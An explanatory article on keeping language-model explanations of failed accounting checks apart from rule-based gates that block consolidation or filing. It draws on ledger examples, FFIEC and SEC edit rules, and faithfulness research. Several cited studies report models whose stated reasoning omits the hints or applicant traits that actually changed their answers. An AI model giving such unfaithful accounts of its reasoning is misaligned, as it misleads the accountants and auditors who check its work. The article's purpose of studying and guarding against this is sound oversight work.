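# Keeping AI explanations separate from binding control decisions in financial reporting systems

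## How accounts are prepared and checked, and where AI now takes part

Financial reporting systems are the software and procedures a company uses to turn records of individual transactions into published accounts. The software checks figures against one another and against fixed limits. When a figure, entry or disclosure fails a check or looks unusual, the system records a finding. Some companies now send findings to a language model, which writes an explanation of what the finding means or what caused it, sometimes including scores.

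A binding control is a rule-based check whose result determines whether a figure may go into the ledger, into the group's combined accounts or to a regulator. The gate is the software that applies these controls and allows or blocks the next step. Keeping explanations separate from binding control decisions means building the gate so that nothing the model writes can change its decision. The model's explanation is still useful to the accountant who has to resolve the problem, but it can sound reasonable and be wrong. Staff with two days left before a deadline have a strong incentive to accept it anyway.

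### From ledger to filing

In a hypothetical group of companies, subsidiary A sells components to subsidiary B. Each time A ships an order, it invoices B, and A's accounting system posts a journal entry that increases A's sales and the amount B owes by the same sum. These entries go into A's general ledger, the master record of its accounts. At the end of the quarter, the ledger shows a balance of $4.80 million due from B.

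Accountants call the work that follows "the close". An early step is reconciliation, in which staff or software compare a ledger balance with a second record of the same thing, such as the cash account with the bank statement. For A's $4.80 million, the second record is B's ledger, which should show the same amount as a debt to A. The two often differ for routine reasons. A may have invoiced on the last day of the quarter and B may have booked the delivery three days later, the companies may have used different exchange rates, or one may have posted a credit note that the other forgot to post.

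Consolidation then adds the subsidiaries' ledgers together and presents the group as if it were one company. A company cannot owe itself money, so the amount due in A's books has to cancel against the debt in B's books, a step known as elimination. If the two amounts are equal, the $4.80 million does not appear in the published accounts, but if they differ, someone has to find out what the remaining difference is. A wrong answer causes errors in other published lines, mainly inventory and profit.

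After consolidation, finance staff do a variance analysis, in which they compare the group's figures with the budget and earlier periods and write down reasons for the large movements. The controller, who runs the accounting department, reviews the result, followed by the chief financial officer and the board's audit committee. A US-listed company then files the accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), quarterly and annually. *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB, the US audit regulator) standard for audits of internal control, requires auditors to evaluate the period-end process from the entry of transaction totals into the ledger to the preparation of the disclosures.

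### Controls, and who answers for them

Internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) is the process meant to keep published accounts reliable. Under the PCAOB's definition, the company's chief executive and chief financial officer design or supervise the process, and the board, management and other staff carry it out. It covers accurate records of transactions and assets, proper authorisation of receipts and spending, and prevention or timely detection of unauthorised use of assets. By definition, ICFR provides only "reasonable assurance", because people make mistakes, collude, and sometimes override the controls they are in charge of.

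A preventive control is meant to stop an error or fraud from happening, while a detective control is meant to find one that has already happened. The comparison of A's balance with B's is partly detective and partly preventive, because it detects an error already in one of the ledgers and, by blocking consolidation, prevents that error from reaching the group accounts.

Controls can also be manual, as when a manager reads and signs a reconciliation, or automated, with software applying a test to every item. Automated controls need protection because anyone able to change a limit from $100,000 to $1 million could defeat the check without altering any figures in the accounts. Companies therefore rely on IT general controls, which govern access, program changes and operations. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) treats these as a basic ICFR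 concept, alongside segregation of duties, which means splitting a task so that no one person can both make and approve an entry.

In US practice, a misstatement is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Many accountants start from about 5% of pre-tax profit, though SEC staff have long warned against relying on a percentage alone. By the rough 5% measure, a $450,000 error would be material for a group with $5 million in pre-tax profit but not for one with $50 million. Companies set the tolerances in their checks well below materiality because small differences add up. If ten pairs of subsidiaries each had balances that differed by $90,000, every pair would pass a $100,000 limit, but $900,000 would be left unexplained.

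A material weakness is a control deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement going undetected. A company's ICFR cannot be considered effective if it has even one. According to the PCAOB, a material weakness can exist even when the accounts contain no material misstatement. So if a persuasive AI explanation can get something through a control that should block it, the company may have a material weakness before it reports any wrong number.

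In the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron and WorldCom collapsed, requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each periodic report, and management to assess ICFR every year. For larger companies, Section 404(b) also requires the independent auditor to evaluate ICFR and give its own opinion. Smaller companies in the SEC's "nonaccelerated" category are exempt from this audit requirement, according to Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*.

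That exemption may soon grow. In May 2026 the SEC proposed changes that would exempt about 81% of reporting companies from the auditor's attestation, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*, although these companies account for only about 6.5% of the market value of publicly held shares. The changes are not yet law. Final rules from the SEC's current programme are expected in early 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), published in November. Management would still have to assess its controls under the proposal, so at many companies the people who run the controls could become the only ones who formally assess them. Elsewhere, Japan requires a management report on controls and an audit of that report, while Canada requires executives to certify their controls but does not require an auditor's opinion on them.

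### Fixed rules and language models

The rule that compares A with B subtracts one balance from the other and blocks consolidation if the difference, ignoring its sign, is above $100,000. Given the same balances and the same version of the rule, it returns the same answer every time, including when an auditor reruns it a year later. A fixed rule can still give wrong results if its limit is too high or its data is stale, but it repeats the same mistake, which makes the mistake easy to reproduce and trace.

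A large language model, by contrast, is a statistical program trained on very large amounts of text. KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) describes it as predicting the word most likely to follow a prompt. At each step the model calculates a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again.

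Most of the variation comes from how each word is picked. Suppose the text so far reads "The difference is due to", and the model gives "goods" a probability of 60%, "timing" 25% and "a" 15%. Many systems draw at random in proportion to those numbers, so in a hundred runs about sixty continue with "goods" and about fifteen with "a". Each chosen word changes the probabilities of the next, so one early draw can determine whether the final explanation is goods in transit or a duplicated invoice.

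Operators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature; at zero, the software always takes the most probable word. Small differences can still occur, because servers that process many requests together may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, and a supplier may replace the model with a newer version. Even at temperature zero, a model could give goods in transit as the explanation every time when that explanation is wrong.

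### Where companies use AI in the close

Surveys differ on how widely finance teams use AI. KPMG's *AI in Finance 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,013 senior leaders in March 2026 and reported active AI use in 75% of finance functions, up from 30% in 2024. However, KPMG changed the scope of its questions between the two surveys, and 58% of the later sample came from technology and financial services firms, which tend to adopt early. Accounting Seed's *The State of AI in Accounting* (2026), a much smaller poll with 128 respondents, found that 63% of finance teams were exploring AI tools but only 16% used them in day-to-day accounting. A vendor-linked Forrester survey of 1,279 decision-makers from early 2026 reported that 11% of core finance workflows run with minimal human input.

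All of these figures come from organisations with something to sell. The safest reading seems to be that most large companies use AI somewhere in finance but few let it do accounting work unattended, which would be consistent with all of the figures.

According to KPMG's *AI's transformative role in financial reporting* (2025), Alphabet's corporate controller, Amie Thuener, described tools already in use that read contracts and draft accounting memos, agents that check every employee expense report, and variance analyses that come with written explanations of the main drivers. Smaller companies can go further. Garner Health, a private firm with nearly 750 employees, has four people in accounting. Its finance chief, Jake Shuster, told The Daily Upside (*Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*) that everything from bank reconciliations to the monthly close "is all really being generated through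 Claude", Anthropic's language model. He added that his staff still need the expertise to recognise good work.

Some of these uses, such as summarising a contract or tidying a memo, do not by themselves change any reported figure. BDO's *AI in Financial Reporting* lists the uses that bring AI into the reporting and control environment: ledger postings, estimates, reconciliations, accounting logic, data classification and account mapping. Account mapping determines which line of the group accounts each local account feeds, so a wrong mapping can move millions from one line to another without anyone posting an entry.

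AI probably enters financial reporting most widely through estimates. In BDO's *Beyond adoption* (2026), a survey of 200 finance leaders, 99% said that their organisation used AI to generate or inform at least one estimate or judgment that its external auditor reviews, though "inform" could cover a single query. While 95% called themselves very or somewhat prepared to explain and support AI-generated figures to their auditor, only 49% had the documentation and processes to do so for all AI-assisted outputs.

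An AI explanation of a failed check falls between the harmless uses and the others. If a model writes "goods in transit", no figure changes until someone acts on that explanation by clearing the finding or posting an adjustment. Software can also take that step automatically. KPMG's 2024 guide contrasts ordinary automation, which routes exceptions to the right person under set rules, with AI that often resolves them "without human involvement", a design that no longer separates explaining a finding from resolving it.

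Finance chiefs seem aware of the difference. Kenneth Paqvalén of Aptitude Software, a finance technology company, told The Daily Upside that the risks and the controls needed differ depending on whether AI is asked to analyse data, recommend something, prepare a journal for approval or act on its own. He would want a person to approve AI-prepared journals before considering anything more autonomous. Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, said segregation of duties should apply to AI tools, so the employees who configure them should not be the ones who approve the accounting results.

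### The $450,000 difference

At the end of the invented group's quarter, A records $4.80 million due from B, and B records $4.35 million owed to A. The $450,000 difference exceeds the $100,000 tolerance, so the gate blocks consolidation and records a finding.

The system passes the finding to a language model, which wrongly attributes the difference to goods in transit. It replies that A shipped and invoiced an order just before the quarter ended and that B has not yet received it. In fact, A's system posted one $450,000 invoice twice for a single shipment. The model's explanation is plausible because timing differences of this kind occur in almost every close and the amount could match a real order.

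The two accounts of the gap lead to opposite corrections.

| | If the goods were in transit | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger in error | B's | A's |
| Correct balance between the two | $4.80 million | $4.35 million |
| Correction | B adds $450,000 of stock and the matching debt | A reverses the second posting, which lowers its sales and the amount due from B |
| What the records would show | A dispatch before quarter-end and a later receipt | Two postings for one invoice and one delivery |

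If the group accepted the model's answer, B would add the stock and the debt, the balances would agree at $4.80 million, and the rule would pass. The consolidated accounts would then include up to $450,000 of inventory that does not exist, and group profit would be too high by a similar amount. Later steps would probably not catch the error, because the check designed to catch it would now show a match.

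Dividing the work between a rule, a model and a person prevents that. The rule compares the balances and holds the consolidation, regardless of the model's explanation. The model offers a possible cause and a place to start looking. The person pulls the invoices and delivery records, finds the second posting and has A's ledger corrected. The rule then runs again on the new balances.

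## How a model explains a finding, and why the explanation is not proof

When the gate blocks consolidation in the example, the accountant receives a message from the language model. A single paragraph of it can contain a restatement of the rule that failed, a list of the inputs that made an entry look unusual, and a claim about what happened in the business. These read alike, but the accountant needs different evidence to check each.

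### Rules, scores and causes

To restate a rule, the model needs only the rule, the two balances, the tolerance and the result, all of which the gate passes to it. The model then writes, for example, that the balances differ by $450,000, which exceeds the $100,000 limit. The sentence is true if it matches the decision record, the stored account of the gate's inputs, rule version and result. Ordinary software can check that match. It can also write the sentence itself by putting the numbers into a fixed template, which is probably safer because a template cannot add anything.

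Some companies run anomaly models, statistical programs that learn the usual pattern of journal entries and score each new entry on how unusual it is. An accountant can do little with the score alone, so a second program estimates how much each input contributed to it. Two common methods for this are LIME and SHAP. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes both as simple models that imitate the complicated model's behaviour on inputs close to the one in question.

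SHAP's contributions add up to the gap between an entry's score and the average score. Suppose the average entry scores 0.10, and a $450,000 entry posted just before midnight on the last day of the quarter scores 0.85. SHAP might assign 0.40 of the 0.75 gap to the hour, 0.25 to the amount and 0.10 to the employee who posted it. Those numbers are right if they reflect how the anomaly model responds to those inputs. They would be the same whether the sale was real or fake, because the model never received the delivery records.

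The language model receives the finding, perhaps with invoices, ledger lines or emails that other software has retrieved. Accountants often attribute quarter-end differences to goods in transit, so a model trained on their writing will tend to do the same. That explanation is true only if A had dispatched goods that B had not received by the end of the quarter, and neither the rule nor the anomaly score can show whether that happened.

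### One difference, four possible causes

In the example, the model's message might give both balances, the difference and the tolerance, and then add that the difference is due to goods in transit. Everything before the last clause is correct. An accountant who compares the figures with the ledgers will find that they match, and may then trust the last clause too. But the same two balances could have arisen in at least four ways:

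| Possible cause | Ledger in error | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Goods in transit | B's | A dispatch before quarter-end and a receipt after it |
| Invoice posted twice | A's | Two postings with one invoice number |
| Credit note that A forgot to post | A's | A credit note in B's ledger and none in A's |
| Payment that A has not recorded | A's | $450,000 from B on A's bank statement |

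If the model receives only the two balances, it cannot tell which of these causes produced the difference, however capable it is. If goods in transit explained 80 of every 100 such differences, the model could still be right 80% of the time by always giving that answer, but it would be wrong every time A's sales or the amount due from B needed correcting.

A good model would probably find the repeated invoice number if it were given A's full list of postings, so the explanation depends as much on what the software retrieves as on the model. A fixed rule that searches for repeated invoice numbers would also find it.

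### Faithful, plausible and correct

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), following Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately reflect the model's decision process, from plausible ones, which sound reasonable to people. Factual correctness is separate from both and depends on whether the explanation's claims match what happened.

"Goods in transit" is plausible but factually wrong. It might still be faithful. If the model wrote that it chose this cause because A invoiced the order on the last day of the quarter, and the date did produce the answer, the explanation would accurately describe how the model reached a wrong answer.

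An explanation that restates a written rule is easy to check for faithfulness. But nobody can directly observe how a language model reached its own conclusion, so researchers use indirect tests. Each test has its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the tests' conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

A controller mainly needs the explanation to be correct, but faithfulness still matters because reviewers check conclusions by checking the reasons for them. Suppose the model's input included last quarter's explanation, which also gave goods in transit as the cause, and the model repeated it while citing the invoice date as its reason. A controller who confirmed the date would have checked a reason that didn't affect the answer, without examining the old explanation that did.

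### How often stated reasons match real influences

One way to measure faithfulness is to introduce a known influence and check whether the model mentions it when explaining its reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor. Another was a statement that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation.

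When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as an influence, so a faithful account should have mentioned it. Models switched in 10,276 of 41,832 runs, and their reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those switches, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The share was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was a supposed earlier answer. That hint most resembles the financial close, where last quarter's explanation is often still in the file.

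These percentages describe the working text that reasoning models write before they answer, and many products show users only the answer. With a rougher keyword count, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of working texts but in only about 28.6% of final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the shares were 93% and zero. An accountant who reads only the final message could easily miss an influence that is stated in the working text.

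How often models acknowledge the hints they use depends on how researchers measure it. In an earlier version of this test, Chen and colleagues (2025) found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and updates to the model explain the difference. Within Young's experiment, a second scoring method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. It would be unwise to quote any of these rates as a fixed property of a model.

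Exam questions also differ from financial tasks. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on loan approvals, which are closer to finance, as well as on hiring and university admissions. They created pairs of applications that differed in one attribute and looked for cases where the decision changed but the stated reasoning did not cite the attribute.

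In one pair of applications with identical financial details, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. In the rejection, the model described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem, but in the approval it said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion, and a reviewer who checked the ratio would have found it accurate in both. Over 2,500 applications the effect was small, with minority-religion applicants approved 3.7 percentage points more often, and the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed.

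Explanations of failed checks often refer to something missing, such as a delivery that B has not recorded. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested such claims with small open models, which chose between short profiles and explained what a rejected profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile did contain the fact that the model had called missing. Rastogi also added facts that really were missing and asked again. In one part of the experiment, this changed the model's choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, so the stated reason seems to have mattered there. The effect did not recur with a different set of models.

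There is good evidence on the other side too. Mayne and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do next. The observer, itself a language model, received another model's answer to one case, such as whether an employee with a certain profile would soon leave. It then predicted the answer to a similar case, once with the first model's explanation and once without. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

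gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts a model's decisions correctly 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with one, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11% to about 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by another model, even a stronger one. So the explanations contained real information about how the models decided. But roughly 5% to 15% of them led all five observers to the wrong prediction, including 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

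This test measures whether an explanation predicts the model's answers, not whether those answers are right. A model that attributed every quarter-end difference to goods in transit, and explained that it always did so, would be very easy to predict even when it was wrong.

Studies disagree on whether larger models explain their answers more faithfully. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, and then checked whether it did. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. However, Young found almost no relation between size and faithfulness, and Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among proprietary models. The results may differ because editing an input to change an answer is a different task from reporting what influenced the answer. For now, a company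 cannot infer from a model's size that its explanations are faithful.

Asking the model to review its own mistake is also a weak safeguard. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify the author of a text by age, then explained their judgments after learning the correct answer. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, using some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114. It also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six in the sessions where it judged independently. Similarly, a model that apologises convincingly for wrongly citing goods in transit as a cause could make the same mistake next quarter.

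### Generated commentary at Getinge

There is less research on explanations of a company's own figures. For *Comparing Open-Source and Commercial LLMs for Domain-Specific Analysis and Reporting*, Koraag, Wagner and colleagues (2025) built two commentary systems with the finance department of Getinge, a Swedish medical technology company. Ordinary code first calculated how order intake or net sales had changed between two periods for each product line and region, and each one's share of the total change. The language models then had to describe the main changes in a few sentences.

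One system sent the data to OpenAI's GPT-4o in a single prompt. The other ran a smaller open model, Llama 3.1, on a local computer in four steps: describe the rows, find the trends, write the summary and check it. Each system wrote 20 summaries. Two controllers had a week to compare them with summaries people had written for the same data.

Both controllers thought the language was professional, but the summaries sometimes left out important drivers or gave too much weight to minor ones. One controller also found unclear or incorrect regions in the summaries. In an example from the local system, the human summary placed two declines in Canada and China, while the model's summary described minor decreases in all regions. Both controllers said someone would still have to review the text before it went into a formal report.

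The study had only two reviewers and did not count errors, so it cannot give an error rate, and companies now have access to much stronger models than GPT-4o. It still shows that the models made mistakes even when the answer was already in the table, since a "main driver" in these summaries was the product line and region with the largest calculated change. The data contained nothing about why customers in one region had ordered more, which managers also want to know. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial spreadsheets, describes the purpose of variance analysis as helping management understand what drives performance.

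In the four-step system, a step meant only to summarise trends sometimes added possible causes, and later steps built on these guesses as if they were facts. One run ended with a description of product features and regional benefits that appeared nowhere in the data. The final step could flag errors but could not send the work back for correction. The same thing could happen over several quarters if a company stores unverified explanations and feeds them into the next close. The simplest protection would be to store each explanation with a note of whether anyone has confirmed it.

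### Explanations that change

The randomness in a model's output affects its explanations too. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanation of its own answer can vary between runs on the same input. It also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make a model's predictions worse.

The order of the data can also affect the order of an explanation. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, asked 11 current models about the returns of Indian mutual funds, which investors can buy in two versions with different fees. When the researchers swapped the table's two columns, the version listed first in the answer changed in 61 of 84 matched pairs, although all the figures were correct and correctly labelled. In an intercompany check, putting B's ledger before A's might similarly change which company the explanation discusses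 first, but none of these studies tested that.

The two DeepSeek-R1 results suggest that model updates add to the uncertainty. A finance team that approves a model's explanations in March could be using a different version under the same name in June. It should therefore at least record the model version with each explanation and repeat its tests after an update. Ledgers also contain text from outsiders, such as suppliers' invoice descriptions, which could influence what the model writes.

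### What a citation proves

Requiring the model to cite a source for every claim helps the reviewer, who then knows which document to open and can spot a claim that relies on an invoice that does not exist. Lunyakin (2026) argues in *Auditable by Construction* that a finance function cannot use a variance explanation that nobody can trace to an authoritative source.

Lunyakin's system stores financial information as a network that links each company to its filings, each filing to its pages, and each page to pieces of evidence. When the system selects a fact, it records the path back to the page the fact came from. Lunyakin tested the system on 145 questions about public companies' filings, using a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and compared it with keyword search and other methods.

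The citation score combined the share of cited records that were right with the share of right records that the answer cited. For example, an answer that needed two records and cited two, only one of them right, would score 0.5. Lunyakin's system averaged 0.515 and keyword search 0.463, so the network improved the citations, but it did not improve the answers. Under a strict automatic check, 11.0% of the system's answers were correct, compared with 11.7% for keyword search and 4.1% for the model with no documents. A more lenient review of 30 answers per system rated 30% of the system's answers correct and 23% of keyword search's, but that sample was too small to show a real difference.

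These low scores partly reflect the small model and the strict marking, so they are a poor guide to what a leading model would achieve. The system could not cross from one company's records to another's, so all 426 pieces of evidence it selected came from the right company, whereas 16.8% of those found by keyword search came from the wrong one. But the system treated the reporting period only as a preference, and when a question named a fiscal year, 20.5% of the evidence came from a different year. For a question about Amazon's 2019 net income, it correctly answered $11,588 million, but its second and third pieces of evidence were from 2017. Lunyakin proposes making the period a fixed requirement too. When run at temperature zero, the model gave identical answers in three passes, but most of them were still wrong.

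Lunyakin did not test the system on variance commentary, but the paper includes a design for it. The design would label each link between commentary and a variance as a causal driver, supporting evidence or correlation. In the worked example, the commentary attributes a rise in operating costs to the company converting contractors into employees faster than planned, and the business unit's controller has confirmed the link. The label "causal driver" therefore relies on a person who knows the business, and the citation only records where the statement came from.

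A citation can also lead to a real figure that answers a different question. In another experiment, Yadav and colleagues gave three models a single record in which an ambiguously named field held a different figure from the one the question asked for. The models gave wrong answers in 96 of 126 cases. On the same questions with every candidate figure clearly labelled, they were wrong in only 7 of 126. In one case the question asked for the net inflow into Indian equity funds, but the record's "growth" field held the change in the funds' total assets. GPT-4.1 reported this figure as the inflow, which was 2.9 times too high. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did better and was wrong in 38 of 126 cases.

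Company ledgers have similar fields, so an explanation could cite the right field in the right ledger and still be wrong about what it measures. For example, "amount due" might mean the balance before or after a currency adjustment.

A second model that checks answers against the data may not catch this. Yadav and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to judge answers that included 96 wrong ones. When they told it what the user had meant but did not show it the data, it rated 18 of the 96 as correct. When they added the data, it rated 43 as correct, presumably because the figures matched. When they also described what each field measures, it rated none as correct. But when it had the descriptions and was not told what the user had meant, it rated 42 as correct. The researchers designed these cases to show how such errors arise, so the counts do not indicate how common the errors are in practice.

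Suppose the model in the $450,000 example had cited A's invoice and the dispatch note for the order. Both documents are genuine and belong to the right company and quarter. They prove that A sold and shipped goods worth $450,000, but not that the goods were still in transit when the quarter ended. B's delivery record shows that the goods had already arrived, and A's ledger shows that A posted the invoice twice. The explanation could omit both of these records and still have accurate citations. Auditors cannot treat inquiry alone as sufficient evidence, and a generated explanation deserves no more trust than an employee's answer. The accountant has to look for records that would prove the explanation wrong, starting here with B's delivery record.

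## How a rule-based control reaches a binding decision

The accountant has time to look for B's delivery record because the gate is still holding the consolidation. Mathematically, the gate is a function:

d = G(x, r)

The software computes the result d, either allow or block, from only the data x and the version r of the rule set in force. The model's explanation is not an input, so a blocked consolidation stays blocked whether the model writes "goods in transit", "duplicate invoice" or nothing at all.

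The explanation can still affect the result indirectly, because a person who believes it may change the input x, for example by adding $450,000 of stock to B's ledger. The function cannot prevent that, so any correction to the ledgers needs evidence independent of the explanation.

### The intercompany check, line by line

To bring in currency conversion, suppose that B keeps its ledger in euros and records €3.75 million owed to A. At the quarter-end rate of $1.16 per euro, that is the $4.35 million in the example. The check could then look like this:

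```
G(x, r):
  1. if a balance, the exchange rate or a date is missing:   block
  2. if any of them is not for this quarter-end:             block
  3. b_usd      = balance_B × rate
  4. difference = |balance_A − b_usd|, rounded to the cent
  5. if difference > r.tolerance:                            block
  6. otherwise:                                              allow
```

Line 3 gives $4,350,000, line 4 gives $450,000, and line 5 blocks because $450,000 is more than $100,000.

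Line 1 matters because many programs treat an empty field as zero. Without it, the gate would still block the consolidation if only B's balance were missing, because the difference would be $4.80 million. But if neither ledger had loaded, the gate would compare zero with zero and allow the consolidation. Line 1 makes the check fail-closed, meaning that an error or a missing answer blocks the step.

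The exchange rate needs the same care as the balances. If someone typed 1.26 instead of 1.16, B's debt would become $4.725 million and the difference $75,000, and the gate would allow the consolidation. Line 2 would not catch the error, because the date would still be right. A separate rule could compare the rate with a second source.

Rounding too early can also change the result. Suppose the balances were $4,800,400 and $4,700,000. The difference of $100,400 is over the limit. If the software first rounded each balance to the nearest thousand, the difference would be exactly $100,000, and the check would pass. The choice between "more than" and "at least" in line 5 determines whether a difference of exactly $100,000 passes, so the written policy has to specify which one applies.

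The gate must therefore test for missing data before it converts, and convert before it compares. Once the data are complete, the order of independent rules should not matter. A gate with n rules allows the step only if all of them pass:

G(x, r) = allow if r₁(x) and r₂(x) and … and rₙ(x) all pass; otherwise block

The rules give the same result in any order, unless one rule can cancel another, as exceptions do. Even after one rule fails, it is better to run the rest so that the accountant gets the full list of failures at once.

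### Why the result must repeat

If the gate could give different results for the same figure, staff could resubmit a bad figure until it passed. If the gate wrongly allowed a given item 5% of the time, the chance of that item passing at least once in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This could happen without any intent to commit fraud, because people resubmit things near a deadline.

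An auditor who reruns the program months later will get the same answer only if x and r contain everything the program used. If the program fetches the current exchange rate or looks up "the latest tolerance" while it runs, it uses inputs that the formula leaves out. A rerun in March could then allow what the gate blocked in December, even though neither ledger has changed.

The decision record should therefore store:

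- both balances as the gate received them, with the company, account, currency and date
- the exchange rate, its source and its date
- the versions of the rules and of the program that ran them
- the result of each rule, the final result and the time

The auditor replays the decision by running the stored version of the rule on the stored inputs and comparing the result with the recorded one. A match is good evidence that the gate applied the rule as recorded, but it doesn't show that the balances were right, which the auditor has to test separately.

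### Rules that no explanation can clear

Many checks flag figures that turn out to be correct, so a gate that blocked on every flag would stop most closes. US bank regulators have dealt with this problem for decades in the Call Report, the quarterly statement of income and condition that every insured bank must file. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of the regulators, set up the Central Data Repository to collect and check these reports.

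The FFIEC's *Guidelines for Resolving Edits* (2006) divides the checks, which regulators call edits, into three types. A reportability edit fails when a bank leaves out an item it should have reported. A validity edit fails when the figures contradict one another, for example when interest-bearing and non-interest-bearing deposits do not add up to total deposits. A quality edit fails when the figures are unusual but could be right, for example when a bank reports transaction accounts but no demand deposits.

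If a report fails a validity edit, the bank has to supply the missing item or correct the contradiction before the repository will accept the report. The guidelines provide no way to submit a written explanation instead. For a quality edit, the bank must correct the data or explain why they are right. In the terms used here, validity edits are blocking rules and quality edits are explainable rules.

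The regulators publish the rules. For a related report on market risk, FFIEC (2026) lists each validity edit with a number, the dates it applies, a plain-English version and a formula. One edit requires three items to add up to a fourth, within $1,000. The tolerance probably allows for rounding, since the formula works in thousands. For example, three amounts of $1,400 each round to $1,000 and add up to $3,000, but their true total of $4,200 rounds to $4,000. A quality edit for the same report, in a separate FFIEC (2026) list, uses "should equal" rather than "must equal" and allows a difference of up to $50,000.

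Even with these formulas, the result can depend on the software. Edit 0105 requires item MR18 to equal the larger of MR16 and MR17, but its formula begins with the condition that MR18 is not empty. Read literally, the formula sends an empty MR18 to the "else" branch, which requires it to equal MR17. Whether it passes then depends on how the program compares an empty field with a number.

The guidelines also require an explanation to give the reason, with dates and amounts. In one acceptable answer, a bank explains that it reports no intangible assets this quarter because it sold mortgage servicing rights with a book value of $345,000, and it gives the date of the sale. Unacceptable answers include "Verified", "Same as last quarter" and "Our CPA has found nothing wrong with this report."

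The repository accepts a report once every failed quality edit has a written comment and no other edit is outstanding, without judging the comments on arrival. An analyst reviews them later and can make the bank resubmit, but under the guidelines this review will not by itself delay publication. The repository's current help page, FFIEC's *Managing Call Reports*, still describes this arrangement. The repository automatically rejects reports with unexplained quality failures and marks reports with explained failures for review. A supervisor can override a rejection in exceptional cases.

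Accepting a written explanation first and reviewing it later probably works for a regulator, which can demand a corrected report the next week. It would be riskier in a company's own financial close, where a review after consolidation might come after publication. A language model can easily write a comment with a date, an amount and a reason, and a gate that only checks whether text is present would accept it. In a company, a failed explainable rule should therefore block the process until a person has accepted the reason.

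Rules can be sorted by whether correct data could fail them. If individual deposit figures do not add up to total deposits, at least one figure is wrong, so no explanation could justify filing them. A balance that has grown 30% since last quarter, however, may be correct. The $450,000 difference belongs with the blocking rules because every possible cause, including goods in transit, requires correcting one of the ledgers.

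### Errors and warnings at the SEC

EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, also separates failures that stop a filing from those that do not. Under the SEC's *EDGAR Filer Manual (Volume II)* (2025), an error suspends the submission, and the company has to correct or resubmit it before the SEC will accept it. A warning, which goes back to the company with the acceptance message, is weaker than a quality edit because the filing goes through without any explanation.

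Much of what EDGAR checks is in XBRL, a format that gives each figure a machine-readable tag identifying what it measures and for which period. According to Toppan Merrill's *SEC fee data issues will now trigger filing suspensions*, EDGAR suspends a filing if its tagged fee data fails a rule containing "must" and issues a warning if the rule contains "should".

The SEC can change a check from one that issues a warning to one that suspends a filing. XBRL US (2026) reported in February that, from March 16, 2026, EDGAR would suspend filings with incorrect or incomplete tagged fee data, for which it had previously issued warnings. Lynn (2026) quotes the SEC's notice, which keeps warnings "in some instances", and traces the change to a 2021 rule. Companies could similarly have a new rule only issue warnings for a few quarters, so that finance staff can count how often it flags correct figures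 before it becomes binding.

A tagged figure can pass EDGAR's checks and still be wrong. XBRL US, a standards body, publishes further checks through its Data Quality Committee. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes three of them, which formed the basis of a competition on auditing tagged accounts. Rule 0015 flags negative values for items that should not be negative, such as a cost. Rule 0117 compares a total with the sum of its breakdown, for example by region. Rule 0126 compares a total with the sum of the items that the filing's own structure lists as its components. The rules are open source, and the free program Arelle can run them on a filing. A company can therefore test its accounts before it files and decide which failures should block the filing.

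A rule of this kind flags a figure but doesn't determine how to correct it. In all 110 of the competition's published practice cases, the expected answer for rule 0015 was the same number with the sign reversed. In real accounts, a negative cost could also mean that someone chose the wrong tag.

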